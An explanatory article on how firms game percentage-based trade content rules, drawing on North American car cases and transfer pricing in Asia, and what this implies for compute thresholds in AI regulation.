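# How Percentage-Based Content Rules Are Gamed, and What That Means for AI Compute Thresholds

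## What content rules and compute thresholds measure

A content rule requires a minimum percentage of a product, service or programme to be local. Under one Pacific trade agreement, a car qualifies for a lower tariff if regional content makes up at least 45% of its production cost. In the 2020s, governments and companies also began to base rules and pledges about artificial intelligence (AI) on numbers, such as the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, the speed of a chip, or the share of a company's computing that goes to a given use.

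Both kinds of rule use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something the regulator cares about but cannot easily observe. A trade ministry that wants factories and jobs measures where parts come from, and an AI regulator worried about dangerous capabilities counts computing operations. Trade officials have watched firms respond to such measures since the 1940s, while AI regulators have only a few years of experience.

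### Why governments write content rules, and what a firm gains

Economists usually call a content rule a local content requirement. Ing and Grossman, in *Local Content Requirements* (2024), date the first one to Australia in 1948, when the government restricted imported parts in the car plants of British companies and tied cheap finance to the fraction of Australian value. The term first meant a compulsory share of domestic inputs in goods for the home market. It now also covers targets for employment, ownership, research and data storage, and softer schemes that reward firms for meeting a target with tax breaks or eligibility for government contracts. On this broad definition, governments introduced almost 200 measures between 2008 and 2013 and more than 500 between 2014 and 2020. The OECD's *Local content requirements* counts far fewer, a little over 145 in roughly the decade after the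 financial crisis, presumably because the two counts use different definitions.

Governments hope content rules will bring jobs, skills that spread to neighbouring industries, and better terms from foreign investors, but the results have often been disappointing. Ing and Grossman point out that content rules, unlike tariffs on finished goods, can reduce demand for local parts. If local parts cost more, a manufacturer that must buy them will probably cut production and order fewer parts of every kind, including local ones. Using a trade model, the OECD also finds lost exports in sectors that the rule did not target. So a content rule can miss its aim even when firms comply fully and don't game it.

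Trade agreements use a type of content rule called a rule of origin to decide which country a product counts as coming from. Without one, an outside exporter could ship goods into the member of a free trade area with the lowest tariff, relabel them, and send them on to the other members at the lower tariffs members charge each other. *A Primer on Rules of Origin as Non-Tariff Barriers* (Kniahin and Melo, 2022) draws on a database of 370 agreements containing some 54,000 differently worded product rules. A test of regional value content, the percentage of a product's value that counts as made within the member countries, appeared in 62% of the combinations of agreement and product. Most agreements set the minimum between 40% and 60%. The next most common test, at 45%, requires the finished good to fall under a different customs heading from its foreign inputs. Many rules combine the two tests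 or offer them as alternatives.

A firm that qualifies no longer pays the tariff. Kniahin and Melo liken a rule of origin to a conditional tax. An exporter that fails the test pays the ordinary rate, and one that could pass will not apply if the paperwork and more expensive regional parts would add more to its costs than it would save on the tariff.

North American car trade shows how firms weigh a tariff against the cost of meeting a content rule. In 2020 the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and began to raise the required regional content of passenger cars from 62.5% to 75%. According to the *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the share of vehicle imports from Canada and Mexico that claimed the tariff preference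 fell from 99.5% in 2019 to 91.8% in 2023. Some producers evidently preferred to pay the ordinary US tariff, which was only 2.5% on passenger cars. Complying became more valuable in May 2025, when the United States put a 25% tariff on many car parts and exempted those that met the USMCA rules. Claims on parts rose from 62.1% of import value in 2024 to 70.9% in 2025. USTR attributes the rise to the tariff, but notes that a change in how the Census Bureau processes import records may explain some of it.

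### The parts of a percentage rule

Any percentage rule has five parts. The numerator is the amount that counts as local, and the denominator is the total it is divided by. The boundary defines whose costs are included in both, and over what period. The cutoff is the minimum percentage the firm must reach, and the checker is whoever verifies the figure.

Each part involves choices that the headline percentage doesn't show. If a gearbox qualifies as local, its whole value may count toward the numerator, including the foreign steel and bearings inside it. This practice is known as roll-up. The cutoff makes the result pass or fail, so a car just short of the minimum faces the same tariff as a car with no local content. Economists call such a jump a notch.

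The boundary gets the least attention but can matter a great deal. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact among Pacific countries and Britain, lets a carmaker average its costs over a financial year when it uses one of the permitted formulas. *Rules of Origin and Origin Procedures*, the treaty chapter as published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), offers several groupings. The carmaker may average over one model line in one plant, a whole class of vehicles in that plant, or one model line across a country. It may include every vehicle in the group or only the exported ones. A model with too many foreign parts can therefore qualify when it is averaged with others in its class that have fewer.

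The firm usually calculates its own content percentage. A US customs regulation, eCFR's *§ 10.734 Regional value content*, assigns the calculation to the importer, exporter or producer. Customs officers verify some claims afterwards, but the firm holds the cost records, and the officers see what it can document.

### Three formulas and one car

Trade agreements commonly use three formulas for regional value content. Suppose a car sells for $20,000. That price covers $9,000 of foreign materials, $6,000 of local materials, $3,000 of labour and factory overhead, and $2,000 of profit and marketing.

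- Build-down starts from the price and subtracts the foreign materials: (20,000 − 9,000) ÷ 20,000 = 55%.
- Build-up counts only the local materials: 6,000 ÷ 20,000 = 30%.
- Net cost first takes profit, marketing, royalties and shipping out of the total, and then subtracts the foreign materials: (18,000 − 9,000) ÷ 18,000 = 50%.

The three methods count different parts of the same car's value as local. Build-down counts everything except foreign materials, so advertising and profit help the car qualify. Build-up excludes both advertising and assembly-line wages. Net cost counts the wages but not the advertising, which is probably closest to what a government means by local production, but it requires the firm to open its cost accounts.

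Treaties usually allow for these gaps by setting a different minimum for each formula. The New Zealand Customs Service's *CPTPP Annex 3-D*, the pact's list of product rules, requires a passenger car to reach 55% by build-down or 45% by net cost, and has no build-up option. The example car passes both tests, but it exactly meets the build-down minimum, so replacing one dollar of local materials with foreign ones would make it fail. It would still exceed the net cost minimum by about five points. A product needs to satisfy only one of the alternatives, so the carmaker would use net cost.

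For many car parts, the same list sets a common minimum for build-up and net cost and a minimum ten points higher for build-down, which only roughly corrects for the difference between the methods. In the example, build-down and build-up are 25 points apart because labour, overhead, profit and marketing make up a quarter of the price. The gap would be wider for a product with more assembly work or a higher profit margin. Not every agreement corrects for the difference. The UK government's *UK Malaysia side letter on automotive rules of origin* sets a 25% minimum for cars under both build-down and build-up.

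Exporters can openly choose whichever formula their product passes. The International Trade Administration's *Regional Value Content*, a guide for exporters from the US Commerce Department, gives the example of a hydraulic pump that sells for $30,500 and contains $11,000 of foreign materials and $9,000 of qualifying ones. Under the build-up formula, the pump reaches 29.5% and misses the 35% minimum. Under build-down, it reaches 63.9%, above the 45% minimum, so it qualifies. It also passes under a net cost rule, with 54.2% against a minimum of 50%.

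The formulas also respond differently when something changes. The table reworks the example car three times, each time from the original figures.

| Change | Build-down | Build-up | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 30% | 50% |
| Price rises by $1,000, all of it profit | 57.1% | 28.6% | 50% |
| $500 of marketing cost stays in general overhead | 55% | 30% | 51.4% |
| $1,000 of foreign materials gives way to local ones at the same price | 60% | 35% | 55.6% |

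The last row is the only one that describes a different car, and the only one in which all three percentages rise. The price increase raises the build-down percentage by two points and lowers the build-up percentage, though nothing changes in the factory. The CPTPP text in DFAT provides for something very like the $500 row. A sales office's telephone bills, office supplies and utility costs count as marketing only if the producer's accounts identify them separately. A producer whose books combine them with general overhead keeps them in net cost, and its percentage goes up.

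### Counting computation

AI rules apply similar methods to other quantities, such as training compute. A developer trains a model by running it over a large body of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. One step of that arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to build a model, as defined by the relevant rule.

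Chip performance is a rate, measured in operations per second, and is easy to confuse with training compute, which is a total number of operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that ideal rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a training run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 53,000 such chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year. US export rules measure chips by total processing performance, which combines operations per second with the precision of each operation. Compute share, by contrast, is the percentage of a company's or country's computing that goes to a given use or place.

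Training compute entered regulation in October 2023, when a US executive order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its provider.

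Heim and Koessler defend compute as a proxy for risk mostly on practical grounds. Models trained with more compute tend to make better predictions, which tends to go with broader capabilities, and broader capabilities create more opportunities for misuse and make failures more harmful. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. The companies that rent out the chips can confirm usage without disclosing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms. Direct estimates of risk would track the danger more closely but are much harder to produce, so Heim and Koessler want to use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny. That scrutiny would then determine which safeguards a developer needs.

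Heim and Koessler also consider training compute hard to game. For a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker and therefore less risky model. The build-down percentage has no such link to local jobs, as the $1,000 price rise shows. This is a good argument about real cuts in training compute, but it does not settle how developers should count that compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method of measuring it existed in 2024. They thought the exact method unimportant because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is fair for models far from the threshold, but the choice of method can determine which side of the threshold a model close to it falls on.

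A threshold of 10^25 operations is absolute. Like a percentage rule, it has a numerator, a boundary, a cutoff and a checker, but it has no denominator. A denominator provides a second way to change the figure. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing, half of it rented, and uses 10 units of its own machines for safety research. The share is 10%. If the company leaves the rented half out of the total, the share rises to 20%, even though safety research gets no more computing than before. An absolute count can't be changed this way, but it depends just as heavily on its boundary, because someone still has to decide which training runs belong to a model, whether later refinement counts, and whose estimate to accept.

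### Why a number moves

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gaming a rule means changing the measured number without a matching change in what the rule is meant to affect. Gaming can be legal or illegal, and some behavior that looks like gaming isn't gaming.

Suppose the carmaker's foreign materials had cost $9,200 instead of $9,000, with the price still at $20,000. The build-down method would give 54%, one point short of the CPTPP minimum. Suppose also that a year later the firm is exporting duty-free.

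The company may have lawfully restructured its business. If it now buys $200 more of its wiring from a local supplier, the rule has worked as intended. If it has switched to another product that the rule exempts, the local supplier gains nothing, and the switch is gaming even though it is lawful.

A firm can use favourable accounting to improve its reported percentage without changing its business. The CPTPP text published by DFAT lets a producer deduct freight, insurance and packing from the value of foreign materials if it has the documents. If $200 of the $9,200 was freight, deducting it lowers the figure to $9,000 and the car qualifies. The deduction is optional, so two honest firms with identical cars can report different percentages.

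False reporting means that the reported figures are untrue, for example because an invoice understates the price of foreign wiring or a certificate gives it a local origin. Audit statistics are a poor guide to how common this is. USTR reports that US customs officers made 961 checks on car parts and used vehicles under the USMCA from 2021 to 2025 and found 230 cases of non-compliance, or 24%. Those cases include both goods that missed the required percentage and firms that sent too few documents or never replied, so an honest firm with bad records would be counted too. The checks also covered goods worth only $90.2 million, while importers claimed the USMCA's tariff preference on parts worth $70.1 billion in 2025 alone.

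A proxy can also become less accurate without anyone gaming it. NAFTA's negotiators drew up a list of car parts in the early 1990s, and any part not on the list counted as North American, wherever it came from. As technology changed, cars came to contain more unlisted parts, so more foreign content counted as local. Audits could not have fixed this, because the problem was the list itself and not false invoices. USTR describes the rule as increasingly obsolete by the time the USMCA abolished it.

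Training compute also drifts as a measure of capability. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so the most capable model that can be trained under a fixed threshold improves over time. Heim and Koessler class this as gradual technical progress, distinct from circumvention. It is a reason to lower the threshold. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also let smaller companies reach the threshold, and experience may show that models just above it pose little risk. Both are reasons to raise it.

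## North American cars: how the accounting for parts changes the percentage

Between January 1989 and March 1990, Honda shipped about 90,000 Civics from its plant in Alliston, Ontario, to the United States duty-free under a new Canada-US free trade agreement, which exempted cars with at least 50% North American content. In early 1992, the US Customs Service concluded after an audit that the Civics fell short and proposed to charge the ordinary 2.5% duty. Customs officials declined to give their percentage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *90,000 Hondas Face U.S. Duty* (1992), a Honda spokesman said that Customs had calculated 46%, while Honda put the figure at about 69%.

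The bill was a modest $16.5 million, or about $183 a car. *NAFTA*, a teaching case on the dispute by Dufey and Ryan, gives slightly higher figures of $18.6 million and 91,506 cars. The 23-point gap mattered more than the money, because it came from two ways of calculating the content of the same cars, and the United States was about to negotiate new car rules with Canada and Mexico.

### The engine and the overheads

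The 1989 formula divided the cost of North American materials and processing by the cost of all materials and processing. US officials intended it to be tougher than the rule in a 1965 car pact, which capped foreign materials at 50% of a car's value. John Simpson of the US Treasury explained the change at a hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Enforcing Rules of Origin Requirements Under the United States-Canada Free Trade Agreement* (1991). The old rule worked like build-down, so profit, advertising and executive incentives counted as local. The new formula excluded such items by counting only materials and the "direct cost of processing".

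Honda and Customs then disagreed about what "direct" meant. The agreement's definition covered costs that a firm incurred directly in production and costs that it could reasonably allocate to production. Honda took this to mean nearly everything related to making the car. Customs ruled that the second phrase did not cover any indirect costs, and it refused to count on-the-job training by engineers from Honda in Japan or royalties that Honda's American subsidiary paid to its Japanese parent. A law journal article, *Rules of Origin, the Canada-U.S. FTA, and the Honda Case* (1993), concedes that some of Honda's claims were questionable. It is much more critical of another ruling, in which Customs counted only the foreign parts when it valued certain engine components, leaving out the American parts and Honda's cost of making the components.

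These disagreements about overheads had a large effect because of how the engine was counted. Honda built the engines in Anna, Ohio, and each had to pass its own 50% test. Honda first argued that Customs should count whatever fraction of the engine was North American. Customs held that the agreement required an all-or-nothing rule, under which a part counted as entirely local if it passed its test and entirely foreign if it failed.

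In an invented example, a car takes $10,000 of materials and processing. Outside the engine, $4,700 of that is local and $3,300 is foreign. The engine accounts for the other $2,000, of which $980 is local. The engine is therefore 49% local, so all of it counts as foreign, and the car's local content is 47%. If Customs accepts another $40 of factory supervision as a direct cost of the engine, the engine reaches exactly 50%, all of it counts as local, and the car's local content rises to 67%. Counting the engine's actual content, as Honda had first proposed, would have given about 57%.

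It is unclear how much of the real 23 points came from the engine and how much from other costs. But the example shows why an all-or-nothing rule for parts is risky. It adds a cutoff for each part to the cutoff for the car, so a few dollars of overhead in one component can decide whether the whole car qualifies.

The evidence fits an accounting dispute better than cheating, which is how some members of Congress treated the case. In June 1991 the New York Times had reported on a leaked Customs memo that put the Civics at 38%, and Senator Donald Riegle told the hearing that Honda had reportedly tried to deceive the authorities. Honda pointed out to the committee that the US regulations had appeared a week before the agreement took effect and merely restated its text. The Canadian customs authority had issued detailed guidelines and a questionnaire, and its audits found that Honda's Ohio-built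 cars qualified. Honda was an interested party, and the Canadian audits covered different cars, but Simpson accepted that officials would have to separate a manufacturer's failure to comply from shortcomings of the agreement itself.

### Roll-up and tracing

The all-or-nothing rule can also favour a carmaker, an effect called roll-up. Suppose a car has a net cost of $18,000 and contains $6,000 of foreign inputs outside the engine. The engine costs $3,000, of which $1,200 is foreign parts. The car's North American content depends on how the rule treats that engine.

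| Treatment of the engine | Foreign value counted | Car's content |
|---|---|---|
| Engine qualifies, and its foreign parts roll up into it | $6,000 | 66.7% |
| Foreign parts count wherever they are | $7,200 | 60% |
| Engine fails, and all of it counts as foreign | $9,000 | 50% |

NAFTA, which took over in 1994, eventually required 62.5%. This car would pass only with roll-up. The engine's own content is 60%, so the first row applies under a 50% test for engines, and the last row applies under a 62.5% test.

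General Motors, Ford and Chrysler thought that Toyota and Honda, which had recently opened North American plants, were abusing roll-up. In *How the US Lost the Fight Over Automotive Rules of Origin*, Johnson (2023), who advised the Canadian government during the NAFTA talks, gives the example of an engine that qualified under the 1989 agreement despite its Japanese piston heads, which then no longer counted against the car. To restrain their two competitors, the Detroit companies insisted that NAFTA use a stricter count that traced materials back to the point where they entered North America (the method in the second row). Tracing turned out to be cumbersome, but Toyota and Honda complied easily because they had simpler supply chains and many North American suppliers.

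NAFTA required carmakers to trace only the parts on a list drawn up by its negotiators. Foreign materials imported under a customs heading on the list lowered a car's North American percentage, even when they ended up inside another component. The list saved a great deal of record-keeping, and it did little harm while it covered most of the valuable parts in a car.

Unlisted parts counted as local wherever they came from, so adding imported ones could raise a car's measured content while its actual content fell. The same car has $7,200 of foreign parts, all of them on the list, so its content is 60% and it fails. Later the manufacturer adds $2,000 of imported electronics that are not on the list and changes nothing else. The net cost rises to $20,000, but the foreign value that counts is still $7,200. The measured content rises to 64% and the car qualifies, although its actual content has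 fallen to 54%. The manufacturer may have added the electronics only because buyers wanted them.

The negotiators could have dealt with this by updating the list. Johnson, in *Do the NAFTA Auto Rules of Origin Really Need Modernizing?*, argued that the three governments could increase North American content by adding headings to the list, raising the percentage, or both. He also doubted that newer technology had made the method obsolete. For example, if a carmaker developed software outside North America, the cost did not count toward the 62.5%. That answers the complaint about software, but imported hardware such as a screen or sensor would still have counted as local if it was missing from the list.

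### The 75% rule and the dispute over core parts

USMCA largely dropped tracing when it replaced NAFTA, and its content minimum reached the full 75% in July 2023. Carmakers must also buy 70% of their steel and 70% of their aluminium in North America. For a car to qualify, each major part, such as the engine, transmission, axles and steering system, has to meet its own content requirement.

A separate wage test requires 40% to 45% of a vehicle's content to come from workers who earn at least $16 an hour. Mexican factory workers earned about $4, so a part from a Mexican factory could count fully toward the 75% requirement and not at all toward the wage test. Carmakers could satisfy the test by moving work to the United States or Canada, or in principle by quadrupling Mexican wages. Dividing up their costs differently would not help much, because the test depends on what workers are paid.

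The three governments soon disagreed about roll-up. The treaty expressly allows it, and Mexico and Canada read this to cover a car's core parts like any others. Under their reading, once an engine met its own 75% test, all of its value counted as local in the calculation for the car. The United States argued that the core parts faced a separate requirement and that roll-up did not apply to them, so any foreign content in them still counted as foreign.

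The difference changes how strict the rule is. Under a 75% requirement, a car with a net cost of $18,000 may contain $4,500 of foreign materials. Suppose its core parts cost $8,000 and just meet 75%, so $2,000 of their value is foreign. On the US reading, that $2,000 counts toward the limit, leaving $2,500 for the rest of the car. On the Mexican and Canadian reading, it doesn't count, so the rest of the car can use the full $4,500. The car would then contain $6,500 of foreign materials, and its North American content without roll-up would be about 64%.

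That is only slightly above NAFTA's 62.5%, though the comparison is rough because NAFTA ignored unlisted parts. Johnson says the carmakers' side got roll-up recognized in return for the higher percentage. If so, the negotiators had agreed to a smaller increase than the headline one, and the US reading would have kept the higher percentage while taking back the roll-up concession. The Canadian law firm Fasken (2023) reports that the US position surprised the North American car industry as well as the other two governments.

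In January 2023 a five-member panel unanimously sided with Mexico and Canada, relying mainly on the agreement's text. Shortly before the agreement took effect, the lead US negotiator had emailed the lead Canadian negotiator that roll-up did apply. The United States called the email irrelevant, but the panel accepted it as a supplementary guide to the agreement's meaning. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg quotes the panel's finding that the United States had shared the Mexican and Canadian interpretation "at that time".

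The decision allows no appeal, but the United States did not apply it. Johnson later wrote that the office of Katherine Tai, the Trade Representative until January 2025, kept insisting on its own reading. Canada and Mexico could have begun to suspend trade benefits 45 days after the final report, but did not. Changing the text would need the agreement of all three governments, and the treaty's first joint review, scheduled for July 2026, was the obvious occasion to seek it.

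In the meantime, carmakers had to plan for both readings, and the generous one seems to have mattered to them. Lopez Espino's study of Mexican car supply chains found that the switch to USMCA reduced compliance about three times as much among parts producers as among assemblers. It also found that roll-up for core parts softened the effect of the higher required percentage, because some producers could round their suppliers' regional content up to 100%.

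### When the carmaker pays the tariff instead

US negotiators had originally asked for 85%, and even North American parts makers had reason to worry about this. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness for Canada's parts industry recalled telling negotiators to listen to the carmakers, because a carmaker could refuse to comply and pay the 2.5% tariff on cars entering the United States instead. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, an advocacy group that favoured stricter rules, also reported that carmakers were vowing to pay the tariff if the requirements became too expensive.

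A firm that gives up the benefit no longer needs to meet the percentage. This isn't gaming the rule, but it can hurt local suppliers more than gaming would. *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin* (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2022) describes a Canadian assembler that buys North American engines to satisfy the old rule and imports its transmissions from Japan. A stricter rule would require it to buy North American transmissions as well. If that costs too much, the assembler stops complying and no longer has a reason to buy North American engines either, unless they are the cheapest.

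The paper's title refers to the Laffer curve, the idea that beyond some point a higher tax rate brings in less revenue. In the same way, raising the content requirement first increases regional content and then reduces it.

The published version of *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin* (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2024) estimates that if assembly plants stay where they are, the 75% requirement reduces employment in car production in all three countries. For light trucks, on which the US tariff was 25%, it increases employment in Canada and Mexico because more manufacturers find it worthwhile to comply. If assembly can move, Canada and Mexico lose more jobs than the United States gains, and North American employment falls by half a percent for both cars and trucks.

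The model behind these estimates treats a car as a very large number of parts. A firm can buy each part inside the region or outside it, at costs that vary at random from part to part. The average regional part costs 1 and the average foreign part costs δ, so a δ below 1 means that foreign parts are cheaper on average. A second number, θ, describes how much costs vary, with a higher θ meaning less variation. If the firm is free to choose the cheaper source for every part, the share it buys inside the region is

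s = 1 / (1 + δ^(−θ)),

and its total parts cost is s^(1/θ). If a rule forces it to raise the regional share to r, it first switches the parts for which regional suppliers are only slightly more expensive, then those for which they are much more expensive. Its parts cost becomes

r^(1 + 1/θ) + δ(1 − r)^(1 + 1/θ).

If the increase is larger than the tariff the firm would otherwise pay, the firm opts out and goes back to s. The model uses shares of parts and the trade agreements use shares of cost, but the two rise together.

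The table applies the formulas to a firm for which regional and foreign parts cost the same on average (δ = 1), with θ set to 4, as in the paper's illustrations. Without a content rule, this firm would buy half its parts in the region. The calculations use a tariff of 2.5% on everything the firm makes if it opts out.

| Required regional share | Extra parts cost of complying | Regional share the firm chooses |
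|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 50% |
| 62.5% | 1.0% | 62.5% |
| 75% | 4.0% | 50% |
| 85% | 8.2% | 50% |
| 100% | 18.9% | 50% |

The firm complies as the requirement rises to about 70%, and then its regional content falls abruptly back to where it started. Firms stop complying at different points, so across a whole industry the decline is gradual. The curve also depends on the firm having many parts to source. With only one part in question, a stricter rule could lead the firm to move it into the region or leave it abroad, but the firm would have no other part to move back out.

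A carmaker pays the tariff for failing the content rule only on cars it ships to another member country, so what matters is the average tariff over all of a plant's sales. *The Unintended Consequences of High Regional Content Requirements* (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2023) compares two Fords. In 2018 the company sold about 76,000 American-made Mustangs in the United States and fewer than 10,000 in Canada and Mexico, so failing the rule would have cost it little on that model. By contrast, it made about 66,000 Fiestas in Mexico and sent some 52,000 of them to the United States. A strict rule can therefore shift assembly toward the United States, because a firm that has given up on complying pays less tariff if it assembles the car in the country where it sells most of them.

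To estimate how many cars are near their breaking points, Head and colleagues used the content percentages that US law requires on new-car labels, together with industry data on where each plant gets its engines and transmissions and where it sells its cars. The percentages vary widely even within one company. An American-made Volkswagen Passat had 61% North American parts with an engine from Mexico and 30% with a larger engine from Germany. Head and colleagues then searched for the distribution of cost advantages that best reproduced these percentages under NAFTA's 62.5% rule. As a check, they compared the fitted model's prediction that 92% of American-made cars entering Canada would use the tariff preference with the actual 2019 figure of 97%.

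The 2023 version gives the fullest set of results. The second column counts versions of a car, usually one model from one factory.

| Change in requirement | Versions that stop complying | Regional share of parts | Parts jobs | Car prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% to 75% | 24% | +2.8% | +2.3% | +0.3% |
| 75% to 85% | 33% | +0.1% | −0.6% | +0.4% |
| 75% to 100% | 63% | −3.0% | −4.7% | +1.0% |

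The head of the Canadian parts makers' lobby had predicted 25% more business from USMCA. If every carmaker had raised its content in proportion, the move to 75% would have increased regional parts by 20%. The estimated gain is much smaller for two reasons. About a quarter of the versions already exceeded 75%, so they didn't have to change. Another 17% had been just meeting the old minimum, and carmakers cut the regional parts in these by about a tenth once they stopped complying. With an 85% minimum, the regional share of parts is roughly at its peak, but parts jobs fall because the cars that still comply become more expensive and lose sales.

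These estimates are less certain than they look. The 2022 draft estimated that the 75% rule would raise employment by 1.2%, the 2023 version estimated 2.3%, and the published 2024 version found losses for cars. So even the sign of the effect at 75% depends on how the model is set up. Both earlier versions found that an 85% rule would have reduced employment, and none of the three is close to the parts makers' forecast. The 2023 version also leaves out the wage test and assumes that parts makers don't build new plants in response to the rule. New supplier plants could make a strict rule work better over time, though Head and colleagues warn that if carmakers can relocate too, the losses could be much worse.

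Between 2019 and 2021, as the content requirement rose from 62.5% to 69%, the share of Mexican cars entering the United States under the tariff preference fell from 99.4% to 86.8%. For Mexican cars entering Canada, it fell from 99.2% to 81.5%. Over the same period, the share stayed at 99.8% or higher for Mexican trucks entering the United States, which faced a 25% tariff if they failed to qualify. The contrast between cars and trucks is good evidence that the tariff drives the decision whether to comply. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the percentage itself, because the wage test and the core-parts rules took effect at the same time.

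The new US tariffs of 2025 made opting out far more expensive. With a 25% tariff on all its output, the carmaker in the worked example would comply even with a 100% requirement, since complying would add only 18.9% to its parts cost. But Fortune (2025) reported that the exemption for cars that qualified under USMCA was to last only until the administration had a process for taxing their non-US content. Under that plan, a carmaker would need one percentage for North American content and another for American content, and a Canadian engine would count only toward the first.

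## Trade between China and Southeast Asia: prices set inside one company

The disputes over North American cars were mostly about which costs to count. A multinational that buys parts from its own affiliates can also change the costs themselves, because it sets the price one branch charges another, known as the transfer price. Every multinational needs transfer prices to keep its books, and most of the time they have nothing to do with trade rules. But they are also used to calculate regional value content, so the company controls one of the numbers in the formula.

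Suppose a company assembles electric pumps in China and sells them to its own sales branch in Thailand for $100 each. The company's Japanese affiliate makes the motor and charges the Chinese factory $62 for it. A trade agreement between China and Thailand exempts the pump from a 10% tariff if its regional content is at least 40%. Under the build-down method, the pump's regional content is (100 − 62) ÷ 100 = 38%, so it does not qualify for the exemption.

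The company can solve this by having its Japanese affiliate charge $60 for the motor instead of $62. The content is then exactly 40%, and the company saves $10 in Thai duty on every pump. The same workers still make the motor in Japan, but $2 of the profit on it now appears in the Chinese accounts. The company could instead keep the motor at $62 and raise the price of the pump to $103.34, which also brings the content to 40%. The Thai branch would earn less on each pump and the Chinese factory more, so the group would lose nothing before tax.

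Both changes work under build-down. Under net cost only the cheaper motor would help, and under build-up neither would.

In a 1998 study of NAFTA, the economist Lorraine Eden noted that a company could raise its North American content by underpricing parts from outside the region and overpricing parts made inside it (quoted in Mukunoki and Okoshi, *Tariff Elimination versus Tax Avoidance*, 2020). The World Customs Organization also lists exposure to transfer pricing among the drawbacks of origin rules based on value. For a long time, though, there was little evidence on whether companies set prices this way.

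### Evidence from Chinese trade records

Abe, Hayakawa and Yang (2026), in *Complying with Rules of Origin and Transfer Pricing*, looked for such pricing under the free trade agreement between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They first used a theoretical model to show that a content requirement gives multinationals a reason to lower the prices of imports from outside the agreement and to claim the agreement's reduced tariffs on their exports to partner countries. These incentives are linked because a lower motor price doesn't help the pump company in Thailand unless it then claims the exemption.

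They then tested the prediction on trade data for individual firms in China. Multinationals that exported products eligible for the agreement's tariffs significantly reduced the prices of their imports from non-member countries. The theory predicts this effect in these firms because they can set some of their own import prices, their exports could benefit from passing an origin test, and only inputs from non-members count against them in that test.

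But an exporter of eligible products doesn't always have to meet a percentage. It may choose not to claim the preference, or its product may qualify under a different test, such as a change of customs heading. An earlier paper by two of the same economists, *How Do Free Trade Agreements Change Import Prices?* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2013), looked at what Chinese firms paid for imports from ASEAN itself. It found no significant increase in the prices of eligible products when the agreement took effect, although quantities rose. This finding does little to explain why prices from other countries fell.

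China's own content rule for cars is a second case. From 2005, a carmaker whose vehicles had less than 60% Chinese content had to pay the 25% tariff for whole cars on its imported parts, instead of an average of about 10%. Swenson (2011) notes in *The Influence of Chinese Trade Policy on Automobile Assembly and Parts* that the ordinary tariff on engines was 9% in 2005, but importers paid 17% on average. If importers paid either 9% or 25% on every engine, about half of engine imports by value were charged the higher rate. The United States, the European Union and Canada challenged the rule at the World Trade Organization, and China withdrew it in September 2009 after losing the case.

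Swenson expected the rule to affect foreign-affiliated carmakers most, because they tended to buy more of their parts from their home countries. She compared their imports with those of other firms, using Chinese trade data for 1997 to 2009. The foreign-affiliated carmakers' import prices fell relative to other firms', and these carmakers also reduced the range of parts they imported.

Both studies found lower import prices among the firms with the most to gain from them. But Swenson points out that a firm could lower its import prices either by manipulating them or by finding cheaper sources. A carmaker that replaces a German part with a cheaper Korean one has really changed what it buys, even though the Chinese parts industry gains nothing. A multinational that expects to export more might also order more inputs and get a discount.

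Import duties could also explain some of the fall that Swenson found. A lower declared price reduces the duty on a part whether or not the car reaches 60%, so even a carmaker that could not meet China's rule would have had more reason to declare low prices once its parts were taxed at 25%.

### Taxes and tariffs can call for different prices

The best-known reason to manipulate transfer prices is to avoid corporate tax. If a company assembles its product in a high-tax country and buys a part from its affiliate in a low-tax country, paying a high price for the part moves profit to where the tax is low. But if the part comes from outside the trade area, a high price also reduces the product's regional content. In Mukunoki and Okoshi's model, a company in this position can set the price that saves the most tax and pay the tariff, buy the part inside the trade area, or set a lower price that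 satisfies the origin rule and save less tax.

Suppose another pump company pays 25% tax on profits in the country of assembly and nothing in the country where its affiliate makes the motor. The affiliate spends $40 on each motor, while an independent supplier inside the trade area charges $45. Assembly costs $20, and the pump sells abroad for $100. With no tariff and no origin rule, the affiliate would charge $80 for the motor. The assembler would report no profit, and the group would pay no tax on its $40 profit per pump.

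With a 15% tariff on pumps that fail the origin rule, the company has three options. If it pays the tariff, it has $25 left, all of which it can book in the untaxed country. If it buys the local motor, it keeps $26.25 after tax. The table shows the third option, in which the affiliate charges the highest price that still lets the pump qualify.

| Required content | Price of the affiliate's motor | Tax | Profit after tax |
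|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $60 | $5 | $35 |
| 60% | $40 | $10 | $30 |
| 70% | $30 | $12.50 | $27.50 |
| 80% | $20 | $15 | $25 |

The company does best by adjusting the price until the requirement passes 75%. Above that, it buys the local motor, which is presumably what the rule was for. In the 70% row, the affiliate sells a motor for $10 less than it costs to make, so profit moves from the untaxed country to the taxed one. Mukunoki and Okoshi find that this reversal can occur when the gap between the two tax rates is small, because the company saves more by using the cheaper foreign part than it pays in extra tax.

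If the tariff were only 4% and the requirement 40%, the company would pay the tariff and keep $36, since qualifying would leave it with $35. A large tax gap also makes paying the tariff more attractive. This example holds the pump's price and sales fixed. In the model, the company also chooses its selling price, but the trade-off is the same.

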